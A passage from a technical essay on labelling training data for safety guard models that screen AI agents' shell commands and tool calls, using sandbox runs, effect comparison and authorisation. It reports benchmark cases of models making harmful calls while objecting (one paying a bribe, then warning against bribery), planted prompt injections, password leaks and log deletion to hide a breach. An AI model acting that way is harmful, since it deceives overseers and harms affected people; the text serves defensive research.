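Software developers who work on *reproducible builds* similarly vary the environment. They build the same program twice, changing the clock, the user name, the language setting and the order in which the system lists files, among other things, and check that the two results are identical. A tester comparing two actions can be less strict, because each action's effect may vary with the environment as long as both vary in the same way.

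Under any plan, somebody still has to think of each property. The tester also has to decide which environments are realistic. Few people set `VERSION_CONTROL` to `none`, so a difference that appears only there may not justify treating two commands as different. Choosing the environments is a decision about *S*, and it's best to make it before looking at the results.

### Waiting longer and building better stand-ins

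Observing each run for ten more minutes would catch some late effects but still miss anything scheduled for midnight. It would also lengthen the original job of 21,000 runs from under an hour to about four and a half days on 32 workers.

A better method is to move the sandbox's clock forward and start the scheduled jobs immediately. The nightly cleanup then runs within seconds, and the comparison shows which files it deleted. The tester has to do the same after the seed, because moving the clock has effects of its own, such as expired logins. This method doesn't help with effects that occur only when a person opens a file or another program makes a request.

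Richer stand-in services let actions go further before they fail, and show what a remote system would have done. But any difference between the stand-in and the real system can produce a wrong verdict. For example, in *'cmd.exe /c move file1 file2' doesn't overwrite existing destination file*, focht reported that Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux, left the existing file intact when one file was moved onto another, whereas Windows would have replaced it. A tester using Wine in place of Windows would have found this `move` command equivalent to one that does nothing. Vermeulen (2020) confirmed the fix in September 2020.

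A tester can find such errors by running a set of harmless commands on both the stand-in and the real system and comparing the results. The tester has to repeat the comparison when the real system changes, and it covers only the commands in the set.

### Recording attempts and reading the code

A failed attempt in a trace, such as `rm -r "$TARGET"` when `TARGET` is empty, is some evidence that the action would do more in another environment. When two actions both fail, a tester can record "no verdict" unless the attempts and the errors are the same.

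Attempts are a noisy signal, though. Python looks for its library files in several places each time it starts, and many of those searches fail, so the rules for comparing attempts need to ignore those failures. A trace also covers only what the action did before it stopped. If a script stops because it can't reach a server, the trace won't include the deletions it would have made afterwards.

The trace also suggests what to vary in the next starting state. When `mv a b` runs, the trace shows `mv` checking what `b` is, so `b` is an obvious thing to change. The same goes for every file that an action opens or looks for. However, a trace of system calls doesn't show which environment variables a program used, because the program receives all of them when it starts and reads them from its own memory.

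Reading the code fills part of this gap. A reader can see that `rm -r "$TARGET"` depends on `TARGET`, and can find `VERSION_CONTROL` in the source code of `mv`. A language model can do this for thousands of variants. In the controller study, some of the models' replies mentioned that the machine's state was missing, although the prompt asked only for "allow" or "deny". Asking a model what an action depends on is therefore more sensible than asking for a verdict that the text can't support. The tester can then build starting states in which those things differ, and run both actions in them.

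But the reader needs the right code. In `mv a b`, the dependence is in the program, not the command, and in the invoice example it is in a trigger that does not appear in the agent's request. For a remote service, there may be no code to read. A reader can also list a dependence that makes no difference in practice, which adds some extra runs, or overlook one that matters, which leaves the false match in place.

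## When the same effect justifies the same safety label

Suppose a tester has run `rm -r backups` and `find backups -delete` from many starting states, and the records match every time. The seed is labelled "unsafe". The argument for copying that label to the variant has three premises:

1. The label depends only on the action's effect.
2. The effect in the sandbox is the effect the action has in use.
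3. The comparison detects every difference in effect that matters to the label.

If all three premises are true, the variant must have the same label as the seed. The second is false for `rm -r "$TARGET"` when the user's `TARGET` has a different value from the tester's, and the third is false when the recorder misses an email. Better testing helps with both, but it can't establish the first premise, because that premise is a claim about what "unsafe" means.

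A model can take a harmful action while objecting to it, which is a good reason to base safety labels on effects rather than on what the model writes. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, along with 21 ordinary tools. In 16,822 cases, the model made at least one substantive call, meaning a call with some real content to a tool that could do more than read data. According to a judge model, 8.57% of these cases combined a harmful call with a refusal or an objection. In one, Qwen3-14B called a payment tool to bribe an inspector, then warned that bribery is prohibited, so a label based on the warning would miss the payment.

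### Permission and purpose

Running `rm -r backups` is routine if the user has another copy of the backups and asked the agent to clear the folder, but disastrous if these are the only copies and the user asked for a summary of a report. The starting state includes whether another copy exists, but the user's request is not a property of the files.

The safety label also depends on the purpose of an action. A company may delete old logs every month, but deleting them to conceal a data breach destroys evidence. A record of missing files would look the same in both cases. One *Lumen-bench* scenario is a request to delete logs to conceal a breach affecting 50,000 customers.

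So the first premise is false as it stands. A weaker version survives. Let *u* be the authorisation, meaning what the user has asked for and permitted, including any purpose they gave. Then the label is

*g(O(a(s)), s, u)*,

where *g* is the rule that people or a policy use to judge harm. If the seed and the variant share the same *s* and *u*, and their effects match, *g* receives the same input twice and must return the same label. This is enough for a generator that rewrites only the command.

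The same effect isn't enough to justify the same safety label if the generator also rewrites the request. One base task in *ProjGuard* is to create a new user profile and delete the current one. In one variant, the user also wants every guest or secondary account removed. Deleting a guest account would exceed the first request but carry out the second, so the same action could need a different label for each request.

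*ProjGuard* avoids this error because a judge labels each run after it finishes. Every base task contains a prompt injection, which is text planted to redirect the agent, but the judge labeled only 14 of the 196 runs used to fit the monitor as unsafe and the other 182 as safe. Labeling every run unsafe because its task contained an attack would have made 93% of the labels wrong.

*BraveGuard* (2026) labels complete runs because the safety of an action may depend on other steps, such as earlier file access or later network traffic. The tester can include the effects of earlier steps in the starting state. For example, if the agent has already copied the backups elsewhere, the copy is there when `rm` runs. Later steps can't be included this way, so when an agent reads `january.csv` and then sends the salaries to a stranger, the tester has to treat the two steps as one action and label them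 together.

Adding the authorisation to the label helps only if the guard model's input includes that authorisation. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that receives a single shell command and some information about file paths, but not the user's request or the conversation. If its training data labelled `rm -r backups` safe under one request and unsafe under another, the same input would have contradictory labels. The guard's developers have to choose one label for both cases, probably the cautious one. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that receives the user's messages as well as the tool calls and their results, so it could learn from both examples.

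### Attempts that fail

The misspelled variant `rm -r backup` deletes nothing, so a label based on its effect would be "safe". *HazardAuditor* instead labels a run unsafe if the agent reads a planted instruction to leak a password and calls a tool with the password as an argument in order to leak it, even if the call fails. If the agent refuses, the run is safe. *HazardAuditor* uses the state of the environment only as supporting evidence.

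This rule suits a guard that has to decide before the action runs, when nobody knows whether it will succeed. It also avoids rewarding an agent for luck, since the same misspelling would delete real data on a machine with a folder called `backup`.

It is hard to tell what the agent was attempting. `rm -r backup` could be a failed attempt to delete `backups`, or an attempt to clean up a temporary folder that the agent had created and already removed. If the labeller decides from the text alone, misleading wording becomes a problem again.

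Research on agents doesn't use a single definition of an attempt. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts operations such as trying to reach an outside network or a protected path, including those that fail or that the system blocks. It warns that the count is not evidence of successful access or malicious intent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) counts a task as attempted if the agent goes ahead without explicitly refusing in at least one of three runs. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) counts partly completed harmful actions together with completed ones, but leaves out runs where the agent was too incapable to reach the planted content, because including them would make an incapable agent look safe. A developer who merges data from such sources could end up with three meanings of "unsafe" in one training set.

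A sandbox allows a more exact definition of an attempt. *DreamGuard* marks actions whose execution *would* cause a concrete hazard, and a tester can check such a claim by changing the starting state. An action counts as an attempt if it does the harm in at least one of several nearby states that the tester listed in advance. If the list includes a `project` folder in which the directory is called `backup`, then `rm -r backup` counts as an attempt, because it deletes the only copies of three files there. `echo rm -r backups` doesn't count, because it deletes nothing in any state on the list.

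Somebody still has to choose the list. If it is too broad, nearly every deletion counts as an attempt to destroy something valuable. The test also can't distinguish the misspelling from the innocent cleanup, because both are the same command. The labeller needs the authorisation and the agent's earlier steps to tell them apart.

Storing attempted and realised harm in separate fields avoids having to choose one for every purpose. A guard that blocks commands can then be trained on attempted harm, while anyone measuring the damage agents do can count realised harm.

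### Changed states and harmless changes

Bonás and colleagues also tested what the models' calls would have done. They replayed the calls in each of the 16,822 cases on a simulated company with invented employees, job candidates and files, starting from the same fresh state each time. The judge had already labelled the cases:

| Judge's label | Cases | Cases that changed the state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
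| Complied with the harmful request | 14,499 | 10,764 | 74.2% |
| Objected but made a harmful call | 1,441 | 998 | 69.3% |
| Ambiguous | 197 | 88 | 44.7% |
| Redirected the request | 685 | 669 | 97.7% |

In a redirected case, the model uses the tools defensively. For example, when asked to conceal the breach, MiniMax-M2.7 refused and reported the request to the compliance department. A report changes the state because the simulated company stores it.

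The table also shows that a change of state is a poor sign of harm. With the two harmful categories combined, 94% of the cases that changed the state were harmful, compared with 97% of those that didn't, so a label based on change alone would do slightly worse than chance on this data. The judge makes mistakes, and agreed with a human on whether a case was harmful in 89% of a sample of 83. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain why the redirected cases changed the state so often.

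Leaving out reports doesn't solve the problem. The replay program classified every change as a message or report to a suitable department in only 99 of the redirected cases. The other 570 contained some other change, such as an ordinary message, and the program could not determine whether it did harm.

An unchanged state does not show that a call is harmless. In one case, a model tried to exclude trainees from poor backgrounds, but its search criteria didn't match any field in the invented records, so nobody was excluded. The same call might have worked on a different database. The replay may also have missed some effects. Its totals list no transactions, although a bribe went through a payment tool that should have created one.

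This objection applies to using change as a label, but not to copying labels. A variant that matches its seed gets the seed's label, so the judgement about harm still comes from whoever labelled the seed. A variant of a report to the compliance department can therefore be labelled "safe", just as a variant of a deletion can be labelled "unsafe".

### Successful commands and damage

*CARE* comes closer to the shell commands in the `project` folder. Liu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, write 600 commands in response to prompts with harmful aims, then ran each one in a container. With no guard in place, 449 (74.8%) ran successfully. The paper calls this the "realised harm" rate, but it counts commands that pass the guard and succeed without checking what they changed, so it doesn't show how many of the 449 did damage.

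The number could be higher or lower than 449. `echo rm -r backups` succeeds without harming anything. If `missing` doesn't exist, `rm -r backups missing` deletes the whole `backups` folder but returns an error code. A tester who relied on exit codes would count the first command as harmful and the second as harmless.

The paper uses the rate to compare guards, not to measure safety. That comparison is reasonable because every guard is tested on the same 600 commands. A training label has to be right for each command, so assigning one also requires the list of changes.

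### What to do with each result

A developer can combine these points in a short set of rules. They apply when the seed does something and the variant runs under the same authorisation:

| Result of the comparison | What to do with the label |
|---|---|
| The variant has the same effect as the seed in every tested state | Copy the seed's label |
| The variant has a different effect | Label the variant afresh |
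| The variant has no effect | Record it as an attempt if it qualifies, or discard it |
| The variant's effect depends on the starting state | Store a separate label with each state |

If a run ends with "no verdict", for example because of a timeout, the variant gets no label until somebody repeats the run or examines it.

When a variant's effect differs from its seed's, the seed's label is generally no longer evidence about the variant, but the variant doesn't necessarily get the opposite label. A variant such as `rm -r backups report.txt`, which does all the harm of its unsafe seed or more, can keep the "unsafe" label if the user permitted none of that harm. A variant of a safe seed can keep the "safe" label only if it does nothing harmful that the seed doesn't do.

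Copying a "safe" label calls for more caution than copying an "unsafe" one, because a false match could teach the guard to allow real damage rather than just raise a needless alarm. A developer could therefore test more starting states and compare a wider set of observations before copying "safe".

For the five variants of `rm -r backups`, suppose the user has asked for a summary of `report.txt` and permitted no other changes. The rules then give:

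| Variant | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `find backups -delete` | Same effect | Unsafe, copied from the seed |
| `python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('backups')"` | Same effect when `backups` is an ordinary folder | Unsafe, copied for those states |
| `mv backups /tmp/old` | Different effect | Needs a fresh judgement |
| `rm -r backup` | No effect | Attempted deletion with no realised harm, or discarded |
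| `rm -r "$TARGET"` | Depends on the variable | One label for each value |

The second variant needs its condition because `rmtree`, unlike `rm -r`, refuses to act on a symbolic link. A tester who never tried a link would copy the label without the condition and seldom notice the difference.

A reviewer would probably still call the third variant unsafe on a machine that empties `/tmp` at every restart, since the user didn't ask for the move and may lose the files. On a machine that never empties `/tmp`, the move is more of a nuisance. A policy could label the variant either way, but the label would have to be based on the move, not on the deletion in the seed.

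The seed's label carries over to the fifth when the variable holds `backups`. When it holds `report.txt`, the fifth needs a separate judgement, which would presumably also be "unsafe".

The stored example then has to contain more than a line of text and a label. A record for the first variant might look like this:

```
action:          find backups -delete
starting state:  project-01, no other copies of the files
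authorisation:   summarise report.txt, change nothing else
effect:          backups and its three files deleted
attempted harm:  yes
realised harm:   yes
label:           unsafe, copied from rm -r backups
```

If the user later permits the deletion, a developer can change the authorisation and reconsider the label without running anything again. If somebody finds a mistake in the seed's label, a program can use the last line to find every copy of that label.

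### What happens when failures are thrown away

Keeping only the variants that run removes misspelled commands and broken code, but it also removes good examples that fail only because the sandbox lacks something they need.

In *CARE*, the container stopped each command after 30 seconds and allowed network connections only to the machine itself. A command that needs an outside server would normally fail there, even if it worked on a user's computer. A filter that kept only the successful commands would discard 151 of the 600.

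Suppose a generator writes 600 deletions and 400 uploads, and that 95% of the deletions run but only 10% of the uploads do, because the sandbox has no stand-in servers. These numbers are invented. The filter keeps 570 deletions and 40 uploads, so the share of uploads falls from 40% to 6.6%. In general, if a category makes up a share *w* of the variants and a fraction *r* of it runs, its share after filtering is

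*wr / (the sum of wr over all categories).*

A guard trained on the filtered data would have many examples of deletions and very few of uploads. If the developer took the test set from the same data, uploads would be just as rare there, so the guard's score would barely reflect its weakness on them.

Giving each surviving upload more weight would restore the 40%, but those 40 uploads may be unusual. They could be the ones that send data to another program on the same machine. Reweighting also fails if no upload runs.

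Repairing the environment is often better than discarding the tasks that can't be completed in it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) deals with websites that language models build for training agents. At first only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed, but three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%. Discarding the impossible tasks at the start would have thrown away about half the data, most of which was recoverable.

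The same approach works for commands if the tester records why each one failed. A misspelled path is a fault in the variant, but if the sandbox lacks a program or server that the variant needs, the tester can add it and run the variant again. Publishing the share of variants that survived in each category would also let other developers see what the filter removed.

### Examples built without running any tools

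Some developers avoid running real tools altogether. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a guard to predict harm several steps ahead. In their pipeline, one language model plays the agent and another generates the result of each tool call. They simulate the results because this is safer for high-risk examples and gives them control over how each risk arises.

It also lets them include situations that would be hard to build. In one of their examples, an agent has set up a lighting program that depends on a particular graphics driver, and later plans to install a newer driver for another task, which would break the earlier work. Testing this in a sandbox would require the right graphics hardware, both drivers and the lighting program, whereas a model can describe the scenario in a few paragraphs.

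The drawback is that nobody checks the invented results against a real system. *Lumen-bench* also gave its models simulated results while they worked, and these could differ widely from the results of the replay. In the case involving trainees from poor backgrounds, the simulated reply reported 54 exclusions, but the replay showed none. In another case, the reply reported 20 and the replay showed 8. The replay is also only a model of a company, but it applies each call to a fixed set of records.

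*JANUS* uses a reviewing model to reject runs that are incomplete, don't fit the task or don't show the intended risk, and the pipeline then tries again. This filter removes the bias towards what a sandbox supports but may introduce one towards risks that the reviewer can detect. Another model, GPT-5.5, then labelled 75,180 partial runs and marked 22,415 of them "potential unsafe", meaning that they had a real risk but no explicit harmful intent. This label is useful when the harm depends on what happens next, but the finished guard blocks only runs that it classifies as plainly unsafe.

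Data built this way, without execution, can still train a good guard. Across four benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 7.1% with the *JANUS* guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with no guard. The most practical choice may be a mixture of real runs for file commands, which are easy to test, and simulated runs for scenarios that would take too many resources to reproduce in a sandbox.

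### Whether checked labels train better guards

No published experiment appears to compare guard models trained on execution-checked variants with those trained on unchecked versions of the same variants, so the practical benefit of the procedure remains uncertain.

The closest safety result is in *SkillAtlas* (2026), which studies agent skills. Its developers used records of actual runs to verify the risk labels of 1,200 examples. Two small models trained on 960 of these examples reached accuracies of 72.5% and 77.0% on the other 240, while the comparison models scored between 45% and 51%. But the comparison models had no training on these examples, so the gain could come from practice on the task, and training on unchecked labels might have produced much of it.

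After ordinary training on labelled runs, the guard in *HazardAuditor* scored 80.5% on a test covering four agent systems, almost the same as *BraveGuard*. A second stage of training, which rewards correct verdicts, raised this to 90.9%. A comparison of checked and unchecked labels would have to use the same training method for both, because a ten-point gain from the method could hide a smaller effect from the labels.

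Studies outside safety have made the comparison more directly. *VeriTouch* (2026) trained robots on real demonstrations alone, on real demonstrations plus unfiltered synthetic ones, and on real demonstrations plus the same number of verified synthetic ones. The verified data improved the average success rate for all four types of robot controller. In *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), success rose steadily with the share of verified examples and dropped sharply when half were unverified.

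Verification doesn't always help much. *SynthRL* (2025), which generates questions to train models in visual reasoning, reports an average accuracy of 57.2% with verification, 55.8% without it, and 55.7% when a different model did the verifying, so a poorly matched check didn't help. A sandbox that differs too much from users' computers might be equally unhelpful. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that training on validated runs improved agents' choice and use of tools, but it did not measure safety.

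An experiment to settle the matter could start from one pool of seeds and variants and build three training sets:

| Training set | How the variants get their labels |
|---|---|
| Inherited | Every variant keeps its seed's label |
| Filtered | Only variants that match their seed remain, with its label |
| Relabelled | Each variant follows the decision table, and people judge those that differ |

All three sets need the same number of examples, and the team should train the same base model on each by the same method, several times with different random seeds. One version of the filtered set should keep the original mix of deletions, uploads and other categories, and another should keep whatever mix the filter produces. Comparing guards trained on the two versions would show how much the selection bias matters. The team could also deliberately mislabel 10%, 25% and 50% of the examples to find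 out how many wrong labels a guard can tolerate.

People should label the test examples after seeing the request and the record of a run on a realistic machine. If the comparison program supplied the labels, the test would favour guards trained on that program's mistakes. The test needs near misses, failed attempts and actions that the training sandbox couldn't support. No seed should appear in both training and testing. *ProjGuard* used runs from the same 50 base tasks for training and testing. It recommends holding out whole tasks in future, partly because variants of one task can share telltale words.

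The test set has to be fairly large. If two guards disagree on 10% of the examples, the team needs about 310 independent examples to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,960, and more if many of them are variants of the same seed. Detecting a gain as small as the one in *SynthRL* would take still more.

The results should list missed hazards and false alarms separately for each category, because a guard trained on a filtered set could get better on deletions and worse on uploads while its overall accuracy hardly changes. If guards trained on the relabelled set did no better than those trained on the inherited one, even on near misses, developers could reasonably use the sandbox only for their tests, where a wrong label directly distorts the score.
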